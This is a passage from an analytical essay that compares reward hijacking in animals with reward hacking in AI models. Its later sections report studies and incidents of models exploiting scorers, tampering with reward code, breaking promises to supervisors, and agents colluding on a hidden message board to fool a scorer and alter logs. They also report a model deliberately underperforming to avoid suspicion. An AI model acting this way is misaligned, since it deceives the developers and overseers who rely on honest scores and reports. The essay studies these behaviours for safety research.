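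Jaffe and colleagues looked at the seven rats in the blocking group that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 74% of their presses for the second cue, a clearly higher share than the weakest responders but lower than their own 91% for the first cue. The drop was not statistically significant, but with only seven rats, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Redish describes the experiment as showing normal blocking in most rats on nicotine and none in the high responders, but the data are less clear-cut. The model may still apply to a vulnerable minority, but these results provide little evidence for that.

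The model has predicted the timing of dopamine surges better. It predicts that a trained animal will have one surge at the cue and another at the drug itself. Researchers have found both with cocaine, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum. The mice that Pascoli and colleagues trained with light also showed both surges.

But the persistent surge doesn't seem to inflate the cue's value as the model requires. In those mice, two bursts of light released much more dopamine than a drop of fat, yet the cue for fat produced a response nearly twice as large as the cue for light.

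Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested the prediction most directly. They recorded from individual dopamine cells while rats heard one tone that predicted sugar water and another that predicted an infusion of remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. If the model were right, the response to the opioid tone should have grown larger than the response to the sugar tone, but the 21 cells they analysed responded about equally to both. The rats worked harder for the opioid than for the sugar water, so the result can't be put down to the opioid being unappealing.

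In a second experiment, one tone predicted water and another predicted water plus remifentanil. The rats responded more eagerly and accurately to the drug tone, but their dopamine cells responded only slightly more to it than to the water tone, as did the cells of rats given salt water instead of the opioid. The opioid's clearest effect was that dopamine cells in rats with a history of taking it responded more strongly to the lever, both tones and plain water. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids strengthen the brain's response to rewards in general, and to whatever else is present where the animal takes the drug.

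These results are strong evidence against an opioid version of Redish's model, but perhaps weaker evidence against the model for other drugs. Remifentanil increased dopamine cell firing gradually, over tens of seconds, whereas the model assumes a surge that acts like a brief prediction error. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* also notes that addictive drugs cause dopamine release that lasts much longer than the release in ordinary prediction errors and is less precisely timed. A faster-acting drug might fit Redish's model better.

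Other models keep part of the idea. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long-term drug use, and it predicts blocking with cocaine. Redish now thinks addiction has many possible causes. Some people may overvalue the drug, while others may take it out of habit, care too little about the future or mistakenly believe, for example, that smoking will make them attractive. If he is right, natural selection would have to remove several weaknesses, because an animal that resisted one route to addiction could still be vulnerable to another.

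### Are drugs too new for evolution to have responded?

In a 1997 paper, Nesse and Berridge described drugs as false signals of a fitness benefit and argued that pure drugs and direct ways of delivering them are new in evolutionary terms. An animal eating a leaf can taste it, feel sick and stop. An injection bypasses these safeguards and acts directly on much older brain mechanisms. People have injected drugs for less than two centuries, so selection has had little time to respond.

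*From Passive Overeating to “Food Addiction”* (Davis, 2013) gives a similar account. People have used coca leaves and poppies for thousands of years, but widespread addiction came with concentrated drugs and faster routes to the brain. Davis cites an estimate that stimulant drugs release about ten times as much dopamine as a normal meal does in a hungry person. In Redish's terms, chewing a coca leaf would produce a small D, and injecting cocaine a large one.

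The novelty account works best for brain stimulation by electrodes or light. The laboratory rat's ancestors never encountered electrodes, so selection could not have prepared rats for them. The account also works fairly well for pure cocaine and heroin. It fits alcohol less well because fruit-eating animals have consumed small amounts of it for millions of years. Clites and colleagues describe a version of the account in which a taste for low doses was once useful and became harmful only when strong drink became easy to get. This would explain why alcohol causes problems for people but, as far as anyone has shown, not for the chimpanzees at Ngogo.

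Lack of time for selection to act can't fully explain why alcohol still captures reward systems, though. Twin and adoption studies suggest that about half the risk of alcohol dependence is heritable, so selection has plenty of genetic variation to act on. And if drinking caused the ADH1B variant to spread in northern China over the past 4,000 years, selection can act against a harmful reward fairly quickly.

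### The toxin paradox

Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein challenged the novelty account in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (2008). A plant toxin that evolved to deter animals should punish those that eat it, yet neuroscientists explain drug use by saying that toxins such as nicotine and cocaine are rewarding. If animals have eaten toxic plants throughout their evolution, selection has had ample time to remove the reward.

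Sullivan and colleagues found evidence of this long exposure in the genes for cytochrome P450, a family of liver enzymes that break down plant toxins. The human versions of these genes show signs of natural selection, some of it specific to particular populations. Our ancestors were therefore probably exposed to drugs, contrary to what the simplest version of the novelty account assumes.

One solution they suggest is the regulated intake of toxins, which Hagen and colleagues took up again in 2013. If small doses of nicotine harmed parasitic worms more than people, an appetite for nicotine could have increased fitness, and smoking would have something in common with a cat's rolling in silver vine. Davis describes other researchers' proposal that coca and similar plants helped hungry people keep going by reducing fatigue and appetite. People do use coca this way, but that doesn't show that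 the brain's response to it evolved for that purpose.

Defenders of the novelty account can reasonably reply that exposure to a toxic plant differs from exposure to a drug. Nicotine from a chewed leaf enters the body slowly, and the liver destroys much of any swallowed nicotine before it can reach the brain. Nicotine in smoke gets there within seconds. Liver enzymes could have evolved to cope with toxic leaves even if those leaves never produced much reward. Like the ADH4 mutation in apes, the enzymes show that human ancestors consumed the chemical, but provide little evidence about whether they liked it.

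The paradox is also less puzzling if a toxin can have several effects at once. A toxin only has to make eating the leaf a bad experience overall to protect the plant. Nicotine acts on receptors for acetylcholine, a signalling chemical that insects and mammals both use for many purposes. Nicotine could therefore poison an insect, make a mammal feel sick and raise the mammal's dopamine, without the plant gaining anything from the rise in dopamine. A cigarette might then deliver the reward with less of the sickness.

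Regulated toxin intake is an especially poor explanation for why animals poison themselves. All five of Deneau's monkeys on codeine died within eight weeks, so whatever regulated their intake failed badly. Regulation that evolved for plants might fail with pure drugs, but that explanation is largely the novelty account. The paradox also has little bearing on electrodes, or on alcohol, which yeasts make rather than plants. Sullivan and colleagues are right that plant drugs are old, but to show that people's liking for them is an adaptation, researchers would also need evidence that people who consumed them in traditional ways left more descendants as a result.

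### When resistance costs more than it saves

Even with unlimited time, selection might not produce an animal that resists every shortcut to reward, because resistance could interfere with ordinary learning. In Redish's model, the brain receives a single error signal, with nothing to mark which part came from a drug. An animal that responded less to dopamine would be less affected by the drug, but it would also learn more slowly where to find food. An animal with a limit on how much it could value anything might also be protected, but it might undervalue a rare and excellent source of food.

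A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that a mutation makes an animal completely resistant to some shortcut, such as an intoxicating plant, but worsens its ordinary learning enough to reduce its expected number of offspring by 0.1%. Animals without the mutation have a one in 1,000 chance of meeting the shortcut during their lives, and those that meet it lose half their offspring. Resistance spreads only if

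chance of meeting the shortcut × loss if it happens > cost to ordinary learning

Here the left side is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, which is less than the 0.001 disadvantage of resistance. Selection therefore removes resistant animals, even though the shortcut is disastrous for the few animals that find it. Selection would favor resistance only if more than one animal in 500 found the shortcut.

If the shortcut becomes more common and one animal in 100 meets it, the expected loss rises to 0.005, and resistance has a net advantage of 0.004. In a simple model of selection, a mutation with this advantage would take about 2,300 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99%. For humans, at 25 years a generation, that is about 57,000 years. So the novelty account can be right even when selection already favours resistance.

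The ADH1B variant probably had an advantage much larger than 0.4%. An advantage of that size would raise a variant from 10% of the population to only about 17% in four thousand years, or about 160 human generations. The ADH1B variant may also have done little harm, because it doesn't alter the reward circuit. The extra acetaldehyde makes drinking unpleasant but leaves the drinker's ability to learn about food intact. Clites and colleagues also describe a different protective variant of the same gene in African-American and some Native American populations. The drug disulfiram treats alcoholism in a similar way, by slowing the breakdown of acetaldehyde.

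Selection can therefore correct a particular weakness easily if the shortcut is common and the body has some way of making it unpleasant. But the resulting defense works only against that shortcut. A person who feels sick after one beer has no protection against heroin, and a defense against the next drug will have to evolve separately.

The loss in the example is also measured only in offspring, and much of the harm that people worry about does not reduce how many they have. A reward can therefore be very bad for health while natural selection barely acts against it. According to Jaffe and colleagues, cigarettes kill about five million people a year, but smokers usually die after they have had their children. Davis notes that selection can favour a gene that shortens life if it increases the number of offspring who survive to breed. Obese mothers, for example, tend to have more children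 than lean ones.

Delayed harm is also hard for an individual to learn from. Redish points out that drugs provide fast rewards and slow consequences, and that all animals care less about what comes later. This usually makes sense, because an animal may not live to enjoy a distant benefit. More patience would protect animals from some drugs but could also lead them to pass up food that won't be there tomorrow.

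### Flowers that put caffeine in their nectar

In the cases so far, the shortcut is an accident from the animal's point of view, and nothing benefits when the animal takes it. In nature, however, another species may benefit from influencing an animal's reward learning. Coffee and citrus plants have caffeine in their nectar, although caffeine is bitter and plants also use it to deter animals from eating them. In *Caffeine in Floral Nectar Enhances a Pollinator's Memory of Reward*, Wright, Baker and colleagues (2013) tested how caffeine affects honeybees.

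Researchers trained bees to associate a floral scent with sugar water, either plain or with caffeine added. A day later, the bees that had received caffeine were three times as likely to remember the scent. Caffeine blocks receptors for the chemical adenosine, and this made neurons involved in learning about smells respond more strongly. These neurons are in the mushroom body, the part of the insect brain where Jovanoski and colleagues activated the reward neurons of flies. A plant benefits if bees remember its scent, because they are then more likely to carry its pollen to another plant of the same species.

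The caffeine in the nectar of these plants stayed below the level at which bees taste its bitterness. Wright and colleagues infer that bees, by avoiding flowers that taste bad, have selected for nectar with enough caffeine to affect memory but too little to repel them. This helps explain part of the toxin paradox, since the same chemical can deter leaf-eating animals at a high dose and attract pollinators at a low one.

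It is less clear that caffeine hijacks the bee. The nectar contains real sugar, so the reward is still at least partly tied to food, and the experiment did not measure whether the bees or their colonies lost anything. A bee that remembers a good source of nectar may be better off. It would lose only if caffeine kept it returning to a flower when better ones were available, and even then the loss might be small.

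A small loss is much harder for selection to eliminate. In the earlier example, suppose that half of all bees encounter caffeinated nectar and that it reduces the fitness of each of those bees by 0.05%. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00025, well below the loss of 0.001 from resistance. (Worker bees rarely breed, so their fitness here means their contribution to the colony's fitness.) The plant would not benefit from a stronger drug that killed or disabled its pollinators. If bees became less sensitive to caffeine, selection could favour plants that produced slightly more of it, up to the point where the bees could taste it.

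## Tests of whether AI models pursue their reward signal

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and tests before it is rewarded for anything, whereas a bee that returns to a caffeinated flower presumably knows nothing about rewards. When a model cheats, it may be repeating something that happened to score well in training, or it may be trying to get a good score. These two explanations are hard to tell apart, and researchers have only recently tested the difference directly.

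### What reward does in training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader can be a set of automatic tests or a second model that imitates human judgement. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm makes this change for each of them:

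change in parameters = learning rate × (score − average score) × direction that makes the attempt more likely

Suppose two of four attempts at a programming task pass the tests and score 1, while the other two fail and score 0. The average is 0.5, so the algorithm makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If one passing attempt fixed the program and the other only fooled the tests, the algorithm strengthens both equally. When all four attempts score 1, the term in brackets is zero and the model learns nothing more, much as an animal stops learning about a reward it fully expects.

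A model can be trained with a reward score without knowing that the score exists. The score is a number in the training program that the model normally never sees, and there is usually no score after training, whereas an animal's brain produces its reward signal throughout its life. So saying that a model was rewarded for X means only that training made X more likely. Saying that the model wants reward is a further claim, that it does X because it expects X to score well and would do something else if it expected the alternative to score better.

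MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a grader model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. The models it graded learned to mention creatures, OpenAI trained new models on some of their outputs, and several models became fixated on creatures. This training can explain why the models wrote about goblins without assuming that they wanted reward.

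### Turner's argument and the replies

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, try to get reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting reward. Many people expected very capable agents to be reward optimizers, because training selects for high reward.

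Turner replied that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins then, so the training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward unless the robot was already having them. The robot may later find out that its trainer delivers reward by pressing a button, but that gives it no reason to press the button. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would have a reason not to, since the extra reward would train it to care about buttons instead.

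Turner also thinks the argument from selection would wrongly predict that animals aim at fitness. Natural selection favoured animals with high fitness without giving them that aim, as Samuelson and Swinkels would expect. Some learning algorithms provably come to maximise reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores every option. Turner points out that, by that reasoning, a person would have to cross the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough.

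The argument is weakest once an animal or AI has experienced the reward. People who never try cocaine don't become addicted to it, but some of Deneau's monkeys began to press for drugs only after they had received automatic injections. Turner accepted that an AI that happened to press its reward button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and suggested keeping the button out of its reach.

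Other critics dispute how far the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on a discussion forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. An agent that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the plan with the most is designed to aim at reward. Turner was mainly discussing algorithms like the one above, which adjust an agent's behaviour without having it predict the reward from each plan.

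More importantly, Turner has since conceded that the 2022 argument assumed an agent would develop other goals before it knew what reward was. But a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about reward, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. This prediction would be wrong only if a model chose a higher reward signal over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the signal itself. None of the results below clearly meets that standard.

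This standard is also demanding, because a model could care about its score without caring about the signal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should take some similar motives just as seriously. Redwood calls these motives "fitness-seeking", using "fitness" in a non-biological sense. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) defines them as motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations, and finds that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though it is still somewhat incoherent.

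### A ladder from flawed scores to represented aims

Much of the disagreement comes from using "reward hacking" for several kinds of behaviour, which can be roughly ordered by how directly they involve the scoring.

1. **Exploiting a flawed score.** In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them again and again. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.
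2. **Altering the scoring process.** In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that were easy to game, beginning with flattery. They then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. The models rewrote it in less than 0.2% of about 33,000 trials.
3. **Acting from a represented aim of being scored well.** Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved late in training, that a user asked for an odd number. Some stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and disregarded the user's request.

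The boat agent is a good example of reward hacking without a desire for reward, since it had no concept of a score. Its circling resembles the behaviour of Singh and colleagues' simulated agents, which stayed hydrated at the expense of eating.

In Denison's experiment on reward tampering, models almost never altered their reward calculation, even though it was plainly accessible to them. Turner takes this low rate as evidence that models don't pursue their reward signal. But the models had never been trained to rewrite the calculation, so even a few cases show that learning to game easier tasks can lead to tampering. Models have also become far more capable since that 2024 experiment.

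The odd-number case is closest to what people mean by a model that wants reward. Højmark and colleagues picked the example by hand, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often. Strict wireheading would combine the last two steps, with a model altering the scoring process because it wanted the reward signal itself.

### Cheating by frontier models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the most capable models of the time sometimes got impossibly high scores on its tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up. The models evidently understood that users did not want this, because they disavowed cheating strategies when METR asked about them.

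METR also tested different instructions, in a comparison that MIRI reprints. The models hacked the reward in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 95% when METR asked them to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase may well be chance, but the request clearly didn't help. Unlike the boat agent, which could not have known that it was supposed to finish the race, these models knew what their users wanted, so ignorance of the task can't explain the cheating.

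In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward-hack on real coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users. Højmark and colleagues suggest that models trained this way come to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. Developers can partly prevent the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. Because the hack earns the same reward either way, the spread of misbehaviour must depend partly on how the model interprets the hack.

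OpenAI researchers ran some of Anthropic's tests on versions of o3 saved during training and found no such misbehaviour, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). However, o3 had rarely succeeded at reward hacking in that part of its training, so this barely tests Anthropic's claim.

A model may also cheat for reasons other than the score. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to the concept of desperation. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model reward-hacked more often and was more likely to attempt blackmail.

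In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own environment, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent several days working together to trick the scorer into accepting such cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

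According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. This is much stronger evidence of a represented aim than a model exploiting a bug it comes across. The agents already had a way to cheat and spent most of their effort getting it past the scorer.

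It is less clear that the models were seeking reward. A score on an evaluation doesn't normally feed back into a model's training, so they may have been working for a score that brought no reward. In Jovanoski and colleagues' experiment, flies similarly endured shocks to reach an odour even though the light that served as their reward was off. In both cases, earlier training can explain why the behaviour continued without the reward.

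The evidence about the agents' motive is also limited. The investigators had six days on site, and noze notes that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the report quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate in the plan.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its goals. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think that its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation. A model can also consider a grader without writing about it. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned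 grading.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried a more direct method. If a model is seeking a grader's approval, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Their procedure works like this:

1. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in code and the leadership double ones.
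2. They train a copy of the model on these documents so that it comes to believe them.
3. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models respond, so the model can't copy an example. The grader's preference must also conflict with another party's. In early trials with only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

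The measure of reward-seeking is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it. A version of o3 from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership valued honesty. When those preferences were swapped, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For a version from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%.

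The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents. The documents made it largely honest by convincing it that honesty would score well, which is worrying because its honesty then depended on the score it expected.

The researchers repeated the test with harmless matters of coding style, where no answer was right or wrong. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average grader gap rose during o3's training. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

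To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. The method correctly identified all three on short programming tasks. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, which may explain the error, so small gaps in the grader's favour are weak evidence.

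Large gaps are more convincing. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, and that version's average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

These results are the best evidence so far that ordinary training can make a model more inclined to act on its predictions of what will score well. They don't show that the reward signal is the model's goal, because the test can't distinguish a model that pursues a grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The researchers also tested o3 before its safety training, and mainly on coding, so the released model may have behaved differently.

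Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a similar trend in o3's written reasoning. "Metagaming", which means reasoning about oversight or scoring outside the story of the task, became more common during training, including in one test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. But metagaming doesn't always lead to cheating. In another test, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, while its rate of misbehaviour ended about where it started.

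### Do weaker models cheat more, or just more visibly?

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so comparisons within a model family are more useful. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* gave five models the same scenarios, including a chess game and a programming task. OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked by far the most, followed by its predecessor o1-preview. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 hacked more than both the older Claude 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4. Cheating therefore rose with capability in OpenAI's models, but rose and then fell in Anthropic's. Claude 3.5, one of the models tested, also judged what counted as hacking, so small differences may not mean much.

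Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every frontier model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). AISI had not prompted the models to cheat, and it counted only actions that went outside the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

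Højmark and colleagues report that METR also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Cheating evidently doesn't disappear as models become more capable, but one model isn't enough to establish whether it generally becomes more common.

A low rate of detected cheating might only mean that a model hides it well. Anthropic found during testing that Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. A weaker model might have submitted the perfect answers and been caught. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in the models' reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways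 that are more harmful and harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's results show that an improvement in a model's behaviour can be hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in its capabilities training to 0.7% in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped mentioning the scoring in its reasoning. In another test, where o3 had a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between the same two points, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

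How often a model cheats seems to depend heavily on how developers train it. The evidence doesn't show that weaker models consistently cheat more or less than stronger ones, though stronger models are probably better at hiding it.

### Images that work like drugs

The closest equivalent to a drug experiment on AI models comes from the Center for AI Safety. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) created what they call euphorics, which are inputs that models strongly prefer. Some are pleasant texts about sunlight and fresh bread. Others are images that look like coloured static to people, though models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or smiling families.

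*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026) describes images made by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a model's preference for the image. One model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, preferred the resulting image to the best natural image after about 75 of the 500 steps. Models that ranked such images alongside 644 text descriptions placed them above at least 97% of the descriptions, including those of a cure for cancer and an end to world hunger.

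The researchers then tested whether models would seek the images out. A model chose repeatedly among four options that looked the same. One led to euphoric images, one to attractive natural images, one to unattractive natural images, and one to images designed to be as unpleasant as possible. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Random choice would have led to euphoric images 25% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the models chose them much more often:

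- Qwen 2.5 VL 32B: 61%
- Qwen 2.5 VL 72B: 82%
- Qwen 3 VL 32B: 78%

The larger of the two Qwen 2.5 models chose the euphoric images more often, so its greater capability did not protect it. But it may just have been better at remembering what each option led to. The two models also presumably saw different images, since images made for one model had little or no effect on others, and the two sets may not have been equally attractive.

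The experiment doesn't support the claim in Gioino (2026), *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the models showed addiction at human-like levels. The models had no work to do and nothing to give up except less attractive images, so choosing their favourite most of the time is more like an aye-aye choosing the strongest of several cups than a rat starving itself.

Another experiment is a better test of displacement because the models had a behavior to give up, their normal refusal of unsafe requests. The researchers presented the euphoric images as a reward while the models handled such requests. Compliance rose, but usually by less than five percentage points and rarely by more than ten. The images did not meaningfully lower scores on standard tests of ability. In hypothetical comparisons, some models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, but the researchers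 call these settings contrived.

The images seem to bypass something, because they get an extreme response without showing anything a person would value. But they are more like a false trigger than a reward signal, because the researchers maximised the preference a model expressed, not the score used to train it. Nothing indicates that the models pursued a high score through the images.

It is also uncertain what the preference represents. Although the researchers optimised only the models' choices between pairs of options, the models' ratings of their own happiness also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7. This suggests that the images affect something more general than a single kind of answer. Williams objects that such tests don't adequately separate pleasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play. In the main part of the study, for instance, the researchers showed models transcripts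 of conversations as if they had taken part in them, then asked which had made them happier. A model could answer by working out how a helpful assistant ought to feel.

A closer equivalent of Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment would give a model a task that it reliably finishes, but let it see the images only if it left the task unfinished. If it kept leaving the task, the images would have displaced behavior that its training had rewarded.

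## What animal hijacking implies about early warnings from AI

If a model kept leaving its work to look at pleasant images, its developers would soon notice that something was wrong. People who study AI risk disagree about whether weaker systems will fail this openly before stronger ones become dangerous. Rats that keep pressing a lever until they starve seem to support the view that weaker systems will, because rats are far less capable than humans and their failure is easy to see.

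### The treacherous turn and the early stumble

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that testing an AI system somewhere safe and releasing it only if it behaves well could fail badly. A sufficiently intelligent system with harmful goals would realise that good behaviour gets it released, so it would behave well until it was too strong for people to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

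*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares this argument to a defence of belief in God. Some believers answer the problem of evil by saying that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. People making either argument deny that we can infer how things are from how they seem. Danaher takes the risk from AI seriously but points out that, on this argument, it isn't obvious that any amount of good behaviour would convince Bostrom that a system was safe.

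Other people expect weaker systems to fail openly first. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that a system with limited computing power would find it easier to have human values than to fake them, because human values are complicated and lies soon become hard to maintain. Goertzel builds on Richard Loosemore's argument about the worry that an AI told to make people happy would put them all on dopamine drips. Loosemore thinks a system that could ignore so much of what it knew about its instructions would have done so from the start, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks.

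Loosemore was wrong about the mechanism, because the models METR caught cheating understood that users didn't want them to cheat. A system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. But METR did catch them, as people who expect early failures would have predicted.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) built a numerical model of the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. They found that differences in expert judgement can greatly change the estimated risk of catastrophe.

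Both sides could also be right at different times. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* describes AI development in phases without sharp boundaries. In the first phase, the main problem is that developers reward the wrong thing, and deception becomes a problem only in the second. If so, how much early warning developers get depends on how long failures stay visible before systems learn to hide them.

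### A gap that opened with human intelligence

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher at MIRI, gives a reason to expect late failure that doesn't depend on deception. He writes that natural selection produced apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't reason about fitness, but their drives tracked it well enough. Humans can reason about fitness, but they didn't start eating and having sex to increase it, and they invented condoms.

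Soares similarly expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to extend far beyond its training, which Soares calls a sharp left turn, and that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not extend with them. The apes were hiding nothing, and anyone watching them would have seen animals that seemed devoted to producing and raising young.

Flies and rats complicate Soares's account. A fly is much less intelligent than an ape, yet a starving fly will pass up sugar for an odour that it associates with the activation of its reward neurons. The gap between drives and fitness is therefore much older than human intelligence. Humans added the ability to exploit it, with condoms, refined cocaine and electrodes. The fly could not have built the light that activated its reward neurons. This supports an amended version of Soares's account, in which greater intelligence makes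 an existing weakness easier to exploit.

### The argument from captured animals

The animal experiments suggest an argument that weak AI systems will give developers fair warning:

1. Weak brains pursue reward at the expense of fitness when a shortcut is within reach.
2. They do not hide it.
3. AI training resembles the process that built those brains.
4. So weak AI systems should show visible reward-seeking before stronger ones become dangerous.

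The first premise has the best support, though it needs qualifying. Only some of the rats with electrodes starved themselves, and most rats preferred sweet water to cocaine. How many animals a shortcut hijacks depends heavily on the dose and on what other rewards are available.

The words "within reach" matter just as much. In almost every clear case, a person put the shortcut within the animal's reach by implanting an electrode, breeding a light-sensitive fly or filling a pump with cocaine. Even the palm wine at Bossou came from villagers' containers.

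AI systems may need less help, because they get so many more attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of stumbling on a shortcut, the chance of finding it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance of finding the shortcut on any one attempt, is one in a million. An animal that makes 10,000 attempts in its lifetime has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a training run with ten million attempts is almost certain to. These numbers are invented, but the boat-racing agent did find its lagoon without help, and training then strengthened the behaviour.

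This reasoning works best for flaws in a score, which an agent can run into by accident. To tamper with the score itself, an agent has to find the code that calculates it and change it in a suitable way, which a weak system will seldom do by chance. Even Denison's models, which had access to the code, almost never rewrote it. Developers who have never seen a system tamper with its reward may have learned only that it couldn't reach the scoring code.

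Testers may therefore have to supply the shortcut, as Olds supplied the electrode. They could leave a harmless copy of the scoring code where a model can edit it, vary how hard it is to edit, and see whether the model abandons its task. But some of Deneau's monkeys began injecting themselves with drugs only after receiving automatic injections, and a model might similarly ignore a shortcut just because it has never been rewarded for using one. If the testers first trained the model to use the shortcut, they would learn how easily the shortcut can draw it away from its task, but not whether it would have used the shortcut without that training.

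### Why animals don't hide it

To hide its lever-pressing, a rat would have to know that someone was watching, that the watcher might disconnect the lever, and that pressing less could prevent this. A rat presumably knows none of these things. People can understand such things, and those with addictions often hide their addictions. So the second premise is true of rats and flies only because they lack the abilities that hiding requires.

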